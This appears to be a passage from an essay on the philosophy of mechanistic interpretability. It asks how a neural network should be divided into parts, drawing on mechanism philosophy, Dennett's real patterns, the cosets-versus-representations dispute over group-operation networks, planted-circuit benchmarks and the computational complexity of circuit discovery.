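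Philosophers disagree about what a part is. By a lenient standard, a part is anything that makes an intelligible contribution to the mechanism's behaviour. Stuart Glennan sets a stricter standard, that one should in principle be able to take the part out and study it somewhere else. An attention head meets this standard because one could run it alone, but a direction in the residual stream probably doesn't, because it does nothing without the weights that write to it and read from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Glennan's standard may be too strict even for biochemistry, where some parts exist only briefly.

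Herbert Simon's standard is easier to turn into a measurement. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are stronger than the interactions between them. Suppose a network repeatedly multiplies a two-number activation by

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(2a+b,\ a+2b)$. If we take the two coordinates as the parts, each affects the other at every step. If we take the diagonals, (1, 1) becomes (3, 3) and (1, −1) stays as it is, so neither part ever affects the other. Simon's standard therefore picks out the diagonals, whatever inputs the network receives. If the matrix instead doubled both coordinates and did nothing else, every direction would simply double, and every division would do equally well. A network's own workings can therefore single out one set of parts, but they don't have to.

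*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies Bechtel's approach to neural networks. Researchers can divide a system by structure, into physical pieces, or by function, into jobs. They then try to locate each job in a piece. For a transformer, the pieces might be heads and neurons, and a job might be "detect the repeated name". This is straightforward if each job falls within one piece. Much of the trouble with neurons and heads has been that jobs often seem to be spread across several of them.

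### Testing whether something is a component

Not every part of a system contributes to everything the system does. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver proposes a test, called mutual manipulability, for which parts contribute to a given behaviour. As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises it, a part is a component of a mechanism if intervening on the part can change what the whole does, and intervening on the whole can change what the part does.

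Both conditions are needed. Stopping someone's heart stops them reading, but starting to read hardly changes the heartbeat, so the heart isn't a component of the mechanism for reading. Running makes people sweat, but preventing someone from sweating for a few seconds doesn't stop them running, so sweating isn't a component of the mechanism for running.

Ablation and patching test whether changing a part changes the whole. Researchers can test the other condition by giving the model a task and seeing which activations change. The 12 neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities met the first condition, because the model needed them, but arguably not the second, because their activations hardly varied from city to city. If the behaviour is naming the capital of one place rather than another, those neurons are needed but aren't components, like the heart of someone reading. If the behaviour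 is answering questions about capitals rather than processing other text, they might be components.

Craver's test has a well-known technical problem. In his account, intervening on one thing means changing it without separately changing the thing whose response you want to measure. But a whole includes its parts, so it is hard to see how anyone could change the whole's behaviour without also directly changing the parts. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, accepts this objection and examines two other ways to test for components. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, defends Craver's test by interpreting it causally.

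With neural networks, it is simple to avoid intervening on a whole and its part at once. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, discusses the idea that components lie causally between a mechanism's input and its output. Engaging a network in a task just means giving it an input, which changes the hidden activations, which then change the output.

Even so, the test is too easy to pass. Makelov and colleagues' copying network has one activation that doesn't affect the output and another that is always zero. The direction that combines them meets both conditions, but no single chain of causes runs from the input through that direction to the output. Machamer and colleagues' requirement that an explanation have no gaps would exclude this direction, at least if we take the network's three coordinates at face value.

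### Two circuits for one job

Redundancy causes a different problem. The earlier network averages the outputs of two XOR circuits, one working from the sum of the inputs and the other from their difference, and any average above 0.25 counts as true. Is the sum circuit a component?

| Intervention | Input | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the sum circuit | (0, 1) | 1 becomes 0.5 | Stays true |
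| Give the sum circuit its activations from (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 becomes 0.5 | False becomes true |
| Silence both circuits | (0, 1) | 1 becomes 0 | True becomes false |

Both circuits respond to the input, so the only question is whether changing either one changes what the whole network does. Silencing the sum circuit changes the number the network computes but not its answer. Activating it when it should be inactive changes both the number and the answer. If one such intervention is enough to make a circuit a component, both circuits are components, which seems right because both are running. A researcher who only silenced circuits one at a time and only checked the answers would conclude that neither circuit is a component.

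Suppose the difference circuit is a backup that is inactive unless the sum circuit fails. Because no ordinary input activates it, it isn't a component of the mechanism that computes XOR, though it is a component of whatever lets the network keep computing XOR after damage. Whether it counts as a component depends on which of these two behaviours we are explaining, and the test doesn't determine which one to explain. The same is true of the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit.

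Craver's test also doesn't determine where one component ends and the next begins. In the XOR network, each neuron passes, and so does each circuit. An arbitrary pair made of one neuron from each circuit also passes, since inputs change it and changing it can change the output. When later weights read along the diagonals, both the straight and the diagonal parts of (3, 1) pass. The test is good for separating what is relevant to a behaviour from what isn't, but two rival divisions of the relevant activity will usually both pass.

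### Levels, and why they need not compete

Biologists have long thought of organisms as hierarchies of parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* traces much of this thinking to the organicists of the 1920s and 1930s, who considered organisation the decisive feature of living things. In the modern philosophy of mechanisms, one thing is at a lower level than another if it is a working part of it. Levels in this sense are local, meaning that they are defined only within a given mechanism. An attention head is at a lower level than the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit it belongs to, but we don't have to decide whether it is at the same level as a neuron with no role in IOI.

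Descriptions at different levels don't compete, because the lower one explains how the higher one is true. For example, the matrix multiplications in an S-Inhibition Head explain how it steers attention. The hierarchy also doesn't need a bottom level that everyone must reach. Rabiza, following Machamer and colleagues, says that explanations stop at parts that researchers in a field find unproblematic, and that practical interests determine which parts those are. An interpretability researcher can therefore stop at matrix multiplication, even though a chip designer would have to go further.

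Williams and colleagues use nested levels to argue that feature splitting may not be a problem, but this argument works only if the smaller latents are parts of the larger one. In Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionary, one base64 latent was replaced by three that respond to different kinds of base64 text. A latent for base64 digits may stand for a narrower category without being part of any mechanism for detecting base64, just as a spaniel is a kind of dog and not a part of one. It would be part of such a mechanism if the network detected base64 by first detecting the narrower kinds and then combining the results. Researchers could check whether the network does this, but the splitting doesn't show it.

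### Divisions that cut across each other

Some ways of dividing a system into parts don't nest within one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the biologist Stuart Kauffman with the observation that every mechanism is a mechanism for some particular behaviour. It also cites Kauffman (1971), *Articulation of Parts Explanation in Biology and the Rational Search for them*, as one source for the claim that choosing a different behaviour to explain usually leads to a different set of parts. To explain how an arm lifts a cup, one would divide the arm into muscles, bones and tendons, but to explain how it loses heat, one would describe the skin and the network of blood vessels, which runs through the muscles and bones without being part of any one of them.

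In the 1970s, the philosopher William Wimsatt compared a piece of granite with a fruit fly. Dividing the granite by chemical composition, density or heat conductivity produces much the same boundaries each time, whereas dividing the fly by organs, cell types or the chemical gradients that guided its development produces different ones. Wimsatt used this mismatch as a measure of a system's complexity. The evidence so far suggests that language models are more like the fly than the granite by this measure, because the boundaries of their neurons, attention heads and learned features don't all coincide.

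Attention heads and the subcomponents of weight matrices already cut across each other, because one subcomponent can act through several heads and one head can contain pieces of many subcomponents. Suppose two heads each contribute to two jobs, and the numbers are what they add to the logit of the right answer:

| | Attending to the previous token | Matching brackets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
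| Head 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Dividing the total by head gives 6 and 6, and dividing it by job gives 7 and 5. Both divisions are complete and correct, and neither is a more detailed version of the other. An engineer who wants to delete a head to save computation needs the division by head, while one who wants to remove the bracket matching needs the division by job.

Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism for this reason, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that cut across each other, each suited to a different aim. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention rather than by how closely it mirrors a unique real structure. A division good for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. They add that being explicit about this would help researchers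 distinguish real obstacles from problems created by their own explanatory schemes.

### Why expect joints at all

Realists, who think that a network has natural divisions regardless of anyone's interests, can reply that an engineer's interest in rows or columns doesn't show that both are equally fundamental. They also have arguments for their own view.

One reason to think that networks have parts that don't depend on what anyone wants to explain is the way they generalise. Sharkey and colleagues describe a basic hypothesis of deep learning, that networks generalise because they use the same computations on many different inputs. A network that had only memorised its training data could use a separate response for every example. If a network handles new cases by reusing computations, then those computations are good candidates for its parts. Sharkey and colleagues hope that a theory of generalisation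 will help to find them, and that this could suggest ways to train networks that come "pre-carved". They also acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature and that superposition might be a useful idea without being true.

Simon gave a more general reason to expect separable parts. He imagined two watchmakers who are often interrupted, each making watches of a thousand pieces. One has to start the whole watch again after every interruption. The other builds stable units of ten pieces and combines those in tens, so an interruption ruins only the unit being built. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each piece, a run of ten succeeds about 90% of the time, while a run of a thousand succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Simon concluded that evolution favours things made of nearly separable units. The argument applies less well to neural networks, because training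 adjusts all the weights together and doesn't have to finish one unit before starting another.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the most explicit defence of the realist view. According to their Explanatory View, a trained network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and the researcher's job is to extract it. They call the ideal version of this explanation the ur-explanation. A researcher's account is "explanatorily faithful" if the intermediate values it gives at each layer closely match the network's activations there. This is stricter than the usual faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs.

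Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the view with Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. They apply it first to networks, which make accurate predictions about data they weren't trained on. This would be a miracle if nothing inside the networks corresponded to the world. They then apply it to researchers' accounts of networks. If an account predicts a network's activations layer by layer and its representations respond to interventions as they should, it would be a miracle if the account were not close to the ur-explanation.

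This is a good argument that interpretability research can find something real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument for this is much weaker. A successful account is unlikely to be completely wrong, but another account could still succeed equally well. Their definition of faithfulness doesn't single out one account, because the straight and diagonal descriptions of (3, 1) both give exactly the right activations. So does a complete record of every multiplication in the network, which they acknowledge is always available and rarely illuminating. Choosing between these requires a preference for some kinds of explanation over others.

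Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such preferences vary. They think the best explanation depends on what the person asking already understands and how they want to use it, including how precise it has to be. They also point out that using an SAE already commits a researcher to the theory that features are sparse and linear. Their position is therefore closer to pluralism than it first appears. They differ from Williams and colleagues mainly in holding that all good explanations approximate a single target.

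### The strong feature hypothesis

A realist about a network's parts also has to say what kind of thing those parts are. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong form, that all of them do. They report good support for the weak form and studies that refute the strong form for some models. They take the distinction from the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, who doubts a still stronger claim, the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning people can understand by itself, so that a large enough catalogue of features would fully describe the model.

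Smith gives several reasons for doubt. A program that counts as it repeats a step ten times needs its counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output, and nobody could work out its meaning from a list of the inputs that make it large. A network could have directions like this. A system may also know things that no direction represents. A chess program can prefer one move to another because a long search ranked it higher, without representing the reason anywhere. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something tacitly, through how it is disposed to act.

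These are good objections to treating a catalogue of features as a complete explanation, and to any plan to make a model safe by checking every entry in such a catalogue, but not to realism in general. The counter and the search could both be determinate parts of the mechanism. Smith, who has worked on SAEs, also thinks they can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false.

### The argument for indeterminacy

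Pluralists can accept everything so far and still think that each purpose has one correct division. A more radical claim is that sometimes, even for a fixed purpose, there is no fact about which of two divisions is correct. Quine's argument about "gavagai" is the natural model for this claim.

To find out whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit-part", a linguist might point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But the linguist also has to translate the word for "same". If it means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker who says yes could still be talking about rabbit-parts. The linguist can always compensate for changing one translation by changing the other. Similarly, someone can rotate the residual stream and compensate by adjusting the weights that read from it.

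For networks, the argument would go as follows:

1. Which parts a network has depends only on its weights, its activations and how they affect one another.
2. Two different divisions can fit all of those facts equally well.
3. No standard for choosing between the two is correct independently of what someone wants from an explanation, and what they want may not settle the choice.
4. So in such cases there is no fact about which division is correct.

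A realist could argue that a network's parts depend partly on its history. Many philosophers of biology think that what an organ is for depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but on this view only pumping is their function, because it helped our ancestors survive. Similarly, a direction might count as a part because its effect led training to strengthen it. Machamer and colleagues would resist this, since they understand a function as a role in some context that people consider important. The historical view also has the odd consequence that two networks with identical weights but different histories could have different parts, although every experiment on them would give the same results.

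The claim that two divisions can fit all the facts is clearly true of some small networks, such as the one described earlier, in which neurons write along the axes and later weights read along the diagonals. Nobody has shown that it is true of the main features of a language model. Repeated circuit searches find different circuits, but many of these match the model less well under stricter tests, so they don't show that two divisions can fit all the facts.

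The third premise is the most controversial. Some of Quine's critics replied that "rabbit" is a more natural thing for a word to mean than "undetached rabbit-part". A realist about networks could say that some divisions are more natural too, and Simon's near-decomposability is a plausible way to measure this. In the network that repeatedly applied one matrix, it selected the diagonals without reference to a researcher's aims. But when the network writes along one pair of directions and reads along another, dividing by what it writes seems as natural as dividing by what it reads. Ranking one above the other would require a further reason. The argument therefore works only case by case, and it doesn't show that networks in general lack determinate parts.

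### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett took a position between the two camps. He proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data uses the pattern and is shorter than listing the data item by item. The description can contain errors, as long as it is still shorter when a list of those errors is included.

Listing a string of 100 ones and zeros takes 100 binary digits. If the string mostly alternates, with ten exceptions, a shorter description can state the rule and list the positions of the exceptions. Each position takes seven binary digits, so the ten exceptions take 70. If stating the rule takes another 5, the whole description takes 75, and the pattern is real. The pattern is also objective, because with any fixed code, fewer than one in 16 million 100-digit strings has a description of 75 digits or fewer.

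But a string can contain more than one pattern. A more complicated rule might take 40 digits to state and leave only five exceptions, which take 35 to list, for a total of 75 again. The two rules disagree about which digits are exceptions. Dennett thought two people could each rely on a different pattern in the same data and both do well, with no further fact to settle which pattern is really there. He had in mind patterns in behaviour, such as a person's beliefs, and connected the point to Quine.

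Applied to networks, Dennett's standard partly supports both realists and pluralists. Whether a division makes a shorter description possible is a fact about the network, and most arbitrary divisions don't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise equate structure with compressibility. But several divisions can make shorter descriptions possible, and they may have different exceptions. The standard's main weakness here is that it doesn't distinguish patterns a network learned from patterns it passes on from its inputs. For example, the latent for "small" in a network with random weights also helps shorten the description of the activations. For a claim about mechanisms, the pattern should be in how the network's parts affect one another, not only in its activations.

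### Why some divisions are more useful

Pluralists judge a division of a network into parts by its usefulness. The main objection is that usefulness needs an explanation. If one set of parts lets researchers predict and control a network and another doesn't, the difference can't be luck and must come from something about the network. If the useful set works because it matches how the network is organised, we might as well call it the correct one.

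Pluralists should accept most of this. A street map and a diagram of the underground are both useful because of facts about a city, and a map with the stations in the wrong order would be wrong whatever its purpose. But different facts make each one useful, and neither is the one true map. Similarly, dividing (3, 1) along the diagonals helps to predict what later weights will do if someone removes a part, while dividing it along the axes helps to predict what happens if an earlier neuron fails. Determinate facts about the weights explain both successes, but they don't single out one list of parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes biological mechanisms in a similar way, as not fictions but not necessarily pre-packaged in nature.

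The objection does refute any pluralism that counts a division as good simply because someone finds it convenient. It also shows that some kinds of usefulness are better evidence than others. A key and a crowbar can both open a door, and facts about the door explain why each works, but we can learn much about the lock only from the key's shape. LoRA and trained steering vectors can reliably change a model's behaviour although the model never contained them, so success at control may only show where that behaviour is easy to change. Correctly predicting what an undisturbed model will do on new inputs is better evidence of how the model is organised.

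Pluralists and realists would expect different results from future work. If the same division worked best for predicting a model, controlling it and detecting deception in it, pluralists would have little reason to deny that it was the network's own. If a different division kept working best for each purpose, realists could still insist that one of them was true, but they would have to explain what it meant to call that division true when others worked better for every purpose but one.

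## What evidence and conceptual analysis can each settle

To compare how well rival divisions work, researchers have to agree on what counts as working well. Someone who doubts that experiments could ever reveal a network's true parts can build an argument on this:

1. Every test of a decomposition relies on some criterion for a good decomposition.
2. Reasonable criteria favour different decompositions.
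3. No experiment can show which criterion is right.
4. So no experiment can show which decomposition is right.

### Testing the premises

Every test relies on a criterion. An SAE's loss weighs error against sparsity, and a circuit search needs a rule for what to put in place of a deleted edge. Hu and colleagues argue that in science generally, what we observe depends partly on the operations we use to observe it. Experiments can't always single out one decomposition, but even a weak criterion can let them refute many. By any reasonable criterion, for example, the hidden layer of the two-neuron XOR network can't hold the variable "A but not B".

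Whether reasonable criteria disagree depends on the network. They disagree in the earlier example, where neurons write along the axes and later weights read along the diagonals, but they would agree if the network wrote and read along the same directions.

Some criteria also fail to capture the idea behind them. Niels and Iván show in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by Wang and colleagues' definitions and still contain a smaller circuit that is all three. A simpler example of how this can happen is a circuit whose three heads add 3, 1 and −1 to a score. Removing the second head changes the score from 3 to 2, and removing the third changes it to 4, so every head appears necessary when heads are removed one at a time. But removing both leaves the score at 3. A counterexample on paper is enough to show this flaw, without training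 a network.

The most doubtful premise is that no experiment can show which criterion is right. Researchers can test a criterion on a case where they already know the answer. Several criteria have failed such tests, though these tests didn't prove any criterion right. Random networks also produced latents with clear descriptions, so a clear description isn't a good sign that a latent is real. Researchers using unrestricted alignment maps found an algorithm even in models that had never learned the task, so finding one this way doesn't show that a model uses it.

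### Judging criteria by prediction

Someone who trusts experiments can judge a criterion by how well the resulting parts predict the network's response to new interventions, edits and inputs. Suppose two criteria divide a network differently, and researchers use each division to predict the results of 100 new interventions. If the first criterion's division gives 90 correct predictions and the second's gives 60, that is evidence for the first criterion.

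Predictive success is also a criterion, but both sides already accept it, and anyone who rejects it has little else to use as evidence. The choice of interventions is a bigger problem because each division may be better at predicting the results of a different kind of intervention, as with the straight and diagonal parts of (3, 1). Which division did better would then depend on how many interventions of each kind were on the list. Anyone who knew all the weights could also work out every result from either division, so the two differ only in how easy the calculation is.

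Predictive success can therefore be a reason to prefer one criterion for a given range of interventions, but not necessarily for every range. This is enough to reject the argument as a general conclusion about networks, but it leaves the narrower conclusion that in some networks more than one division will pass every test people care about.

### From causal relevance to causal role

Researchers have to rule out ordinary gaps in the evidence before drawing even that conclusion about a real network, and the principles from Hu and colleagues are mainly useful for this. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the explanatory object (neurons, features, circuits or patterns across a population) as a hypothesis. A promising result from a method that looks for neurons doesn't show that neurons are the right level. Researchers who find a selective neuron can check whether the computation survives in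 the rest of the population. If they find a population pattern instead, they can check whether a few neurons are enough to produce it.

Hu and colleagues also separate causal relevance from causal role. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so the first result showed that the region mattered but not what it did. Ablating an attention head can mislead researchers in the same way. To test the head's role, they have to state which operation it performs and predict which later quantities should change and which should not.

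Several interventions together can reveal an organisation that a single intervention would not, as a study of mice shows. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain sustain a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. The two sides might do this independently, redundantly, or by depending on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity departed from this pattern but recovered soon after the silencing ended. After they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. So either side could maintain the plan, and the undisturbed side could restore the other.

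The last principle is to look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. Hu and colleagues cite circuit studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components carrying it changed, which suggests explaining the behaviour at the level of the algorithm. The principle is useful, but a feature can also recur because of the method used to find it, as "blue square" would in every run of an SAE that favours compounds. Looking for invariants also helps when the choice between decompositions really is arbitrary. Rotating the residual stream changes every coordinate but not how strongly a later neuron responds to what an earlier neuron writes, so researchers can report that response without choosing coordinates.

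### Two accounts of one kind of network

One dispute that has gone through most of these stages concerns small networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of a set of objects; five objects, for example, have 120 permutations. The network receives two of these and has to output the permutation that results from doing one after the other. Mathematicians call such a system of operations a group. The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a number that depends on one permutation to a number that depends on the other, applies a ReLU, and raises or lowers the scores of the 120 possible answers.

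Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns each permutation a matrix, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. In the "sign" representation, each matrix is a single number, 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The "standard" representation uses four-by-four matrices. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for permutations $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

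$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the representation, $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $c$ is the right answer, because undoing it then puts every object back in its place.

The evidence looked strong. The traces for the sign and standard representations together accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the product matrices from the hidden activations almost exactly. Removing the part of the activations that carried the standard product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

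Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and found no matrix multiplication except for the sign. They concluded that the neurons track cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move object 1 to position 5. In a typical neuron, one permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it moves object 1 to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The other contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which of the five positions it moves to position 5:

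| Where the first permutation moves object 1 | What the second moves to position 5 | Sum | Does object 1 end in position 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 | Position 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | Yes |
| Position 2 | Position 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | No |
| Position 4 | Position 2 | −2 − 2 = −4 | No |

The sum is zero exactly when object 1 ends in position 5. The ReLU also outputs zero for negative sums, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. Both neurons output zero only if object 1 ends in position 5, and otherwise they lower the scores of answers that put it there. Repeating the test for all 25 combinations of object and position leaves one answer.

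Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence also fitted their account. The scores, for example, fit both. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of objects that the correct answer and the candidate put in the same place, minus one. The correct answer matches on all five objects and scores 4, while an answer with two objects swapped matches on three and scores 2. A network that only counted matches would therefore produce the same scores that the matrix account predicts.

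Stander and colleagues also tried interventions, such as replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This drop makes sense if neurons test for a sum of zero, because with the absolute value each neuron no longer needs a partner. The researchers saw no reason to expect it under the matrix account.

### What settled the dispute, and what did not

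Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly. The four-dimensional space of the standard representation contains five evenly spaced vectors, one per object, and the representation's matrices rearrange them. Projecting those vectors onto a single direction gives the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. A neuron with these values therefore fits a representation and is also constant on each coset. Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron input with both properties must have this form.

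Neither earlier account had explained how the neurons fit together. In the combined account, a circuit has neurons for all 25 pairs of vectors, and all of them read along the same direction. This also explains why networks in the first study learned the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The other representation needs at least ten vectors, so its circuit needs at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

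To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that take a network and an explanation of it and return a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false. Each program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. For example, if the ideal network scores the right answer at least 10 points above every other answer, and its differences from the real network could reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right too. A good explanation makes this calculation quicker than trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

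Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Trying every pair took 2.2 seconds on average, while the check based on the combined account took 0.75 seconds. That check guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for the other half. The check based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues accept that this is not strong evidence against the coset explanation, because an informal explanation has to be translated into a program and their translation may have been too pessimistic.

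The failures of their own account were more useful. Inspection confirmed that 45 of the networks departed from it, for example because different neurons read along different directions. All 100 networks had the neuron properties reported in the earlier studies, so those properties alone weren't enough to tell which networks fit the account.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that could provide useful cosets, yet the results went the same way:

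| Change to the network | Permutations | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | Accuracy 1% | Accuracy 4% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | Accuracy 0% | Accuracy 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | Accuracy 100% | Accuracy 99.7% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | Loss falls | Loss falls |

The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supported it only weakly, because networks that can't use exact cosets also passed.

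Later work has mostly accepted the reconciliation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts and reaches essentially their main claim in a different way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition use "approximate cosets", which would extend a looser version of the coset account to the networks that served as a control. How loosely "coset" can be defined and still explain anything is a conceptual question, but experiments can test each precise version of the account.

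*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that it is a theorem that the representation-based algorithm gives the right answer, but an empirical finding that trained networks implement it. Researchers still find out which representations training selects only afterwards. The paper also describes networks for finite groups whose function determines their weights, up to a change of basis at each neuron, so mathematics can settle even more in favourable cases.

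About half of the networks remained only partly explained. It is also unsettled whether to describe five vectors in a space or the positions of five objects, but for the networks that fit the combined account, the choice makes no difference to any claim about the weights. The original disagreement was partly about such wording and partly about what the neurons compute, and only the question about the neurons needed experiments.

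### Networks with planted mechanisms

Researchers had to discover the mechanism in the permutation networks, but they can avoid this step by building a known one into a network. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that does this, so researchers can test their methods on a model they fully understand. Because compiled weights look quite unlike trained ones, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 transformers trained to implement circuits from compiled programs, and one trained to implement a simplified IOI circuit.

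All of the networks pass two tests perfectly. Swapping activations in the parts assigned to a variable changes the output as the program predicts, and changing the other parts does not affect the output. A network that passed only the first test could contain the planted circuit and also do the task in some other way.

Planting does not always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to this collection. It excluded 21 because the trained transformers didn't reproduce the programs' behaviour on new inputs, and one more because it took too long to compile.

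Failing to recover a planted circuit is strong evidence against a method. Success is weaker evidence in its favor, because a trained network may not contain a circuit as clearly defined as the planted one. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six published circuits. The hard-coded circuits had the ideal properties, while those discovered in trained transformers had them to varying degrees. The discovered circuits may be inaccurate, or the trained models may have no circuits that fit the ideal.

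The designer's division also may not be the only good one. In the earlier example, two neurons compute ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$), and later weights use only their sum and difference. One programmer could write this network with the variables "amount above zero" and "amount below zero", and another could write it with "absolute value" and "signed value", implementing each using both neurons. The two programs could produce identical weights, so nobody could tell from the network who had written it. A benchmark based on the first program would still score the second programmer's variables as wrong.

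When a programmer plants variables in a network, we know how the network got its weights and that at least one good description of them exists. Someone who thinks a network's history determines its parts could say that the programmer's variables are the true ones, but anyone else would need a further reason to prefer them.

### When the answer is too hard to compute

A precisely stated question about circuits can still be too hard to compute. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved one such question NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. The question is whether some set of at most *u* neurons would give the same output as the whole network on a given input, with all the other neurons removed. Unless P equals NP, no method can answer it in polynomial time for every network. Trying every subset is impractical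 even with only 100 neurons, which have about 10³⁰ subsets. Checking a billion per second would take around 40 trillion years.

Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input makes the problem even harder. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that match a model on a test set can fail elsewhere. It is also hard to count the circuits that meet a standard, or to find a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit. These two problems are the most relevant to whether rival circuits share a common core.

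An easier goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and has at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. Removing neurons one at a time will find one, because the whole network works and an empty one doesn't, so the output must change at some step. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal, though it may contain many useless neurons, and a different order of removal could give a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which also deletes one component at a time, is well suited to finding such circuits. That fits the earlier finding that ACDC's results depend on the order in which it examines the heads.

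These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have structure that makes them easier cases. Adolfi and colleagues say this is possible but that the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

Computational hardness does not make an answer indeterminate. The smallest sufficient circuit has a definite size even if nobody can compute it, just as a huge number has definite prime factors before anyone finds them. Conversely, the choice of coordinates for the residual stream is easy to analyse but still indeterminate. Hardness does take some support away from both realists and pluralists, because failing to find a unique circuit is poor evidence that none exists, and failing to find a difference between two circuits is poor evidence that they agree on every input.

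### Three versions of mechanics

If two descriptions did agree on everything, they might not be rivals at all. Physicists have such descriptions for a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, at a distance $q$ from its resting point. Isaac Newton's version relates force to acceleration:

$$m\ddot q = -kq$$

where each dot means a rate of change over time. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's version starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy and applies a general rule to it:

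$$L = \tfrac12 m\dot q^2 - \tfrac12 kq^2, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot q} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}$$

William Rowan Hamilton's version uses the total energy, written in terms of position and momentum $p$:

$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac12 kq^2, \qquad \dot q = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p} = \frac{p}{m}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = -kq$$

Working out the derivatives in either version gives Newton's equation again. *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) states the general theorem that the three are equivalent for any number of particles moving in a potential.

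Whether two theories with the same observable consequences are one theory is a question for philosophers as well as physicists. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) describes how the physicist Heinrich Hertz compared two "images" of mechanics that seemed to agree in every observable consequence. Hertz thought they still suggested different pictures of the physical world and proposed choosing between them on other grounds. John von Neumann, by contrast, argued that two early versions of quantum mechanics were equivalent.

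For the spring, there seems little to argue about, because we can translate statements about velocity into statements about momentum and back. Some systems don't allow this. *Noether's first theorem in Hamiltonian mechanics* (2015) notes that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions are equivalent only if the Lagrangian is hyperregular, which roughly means that each momentum corresponds to exactly one velocity. If $L$ contained velocity only in a term such as $3\dot q$, the momentum would be 3 at every speed, so we couldn't recover the speed from it.

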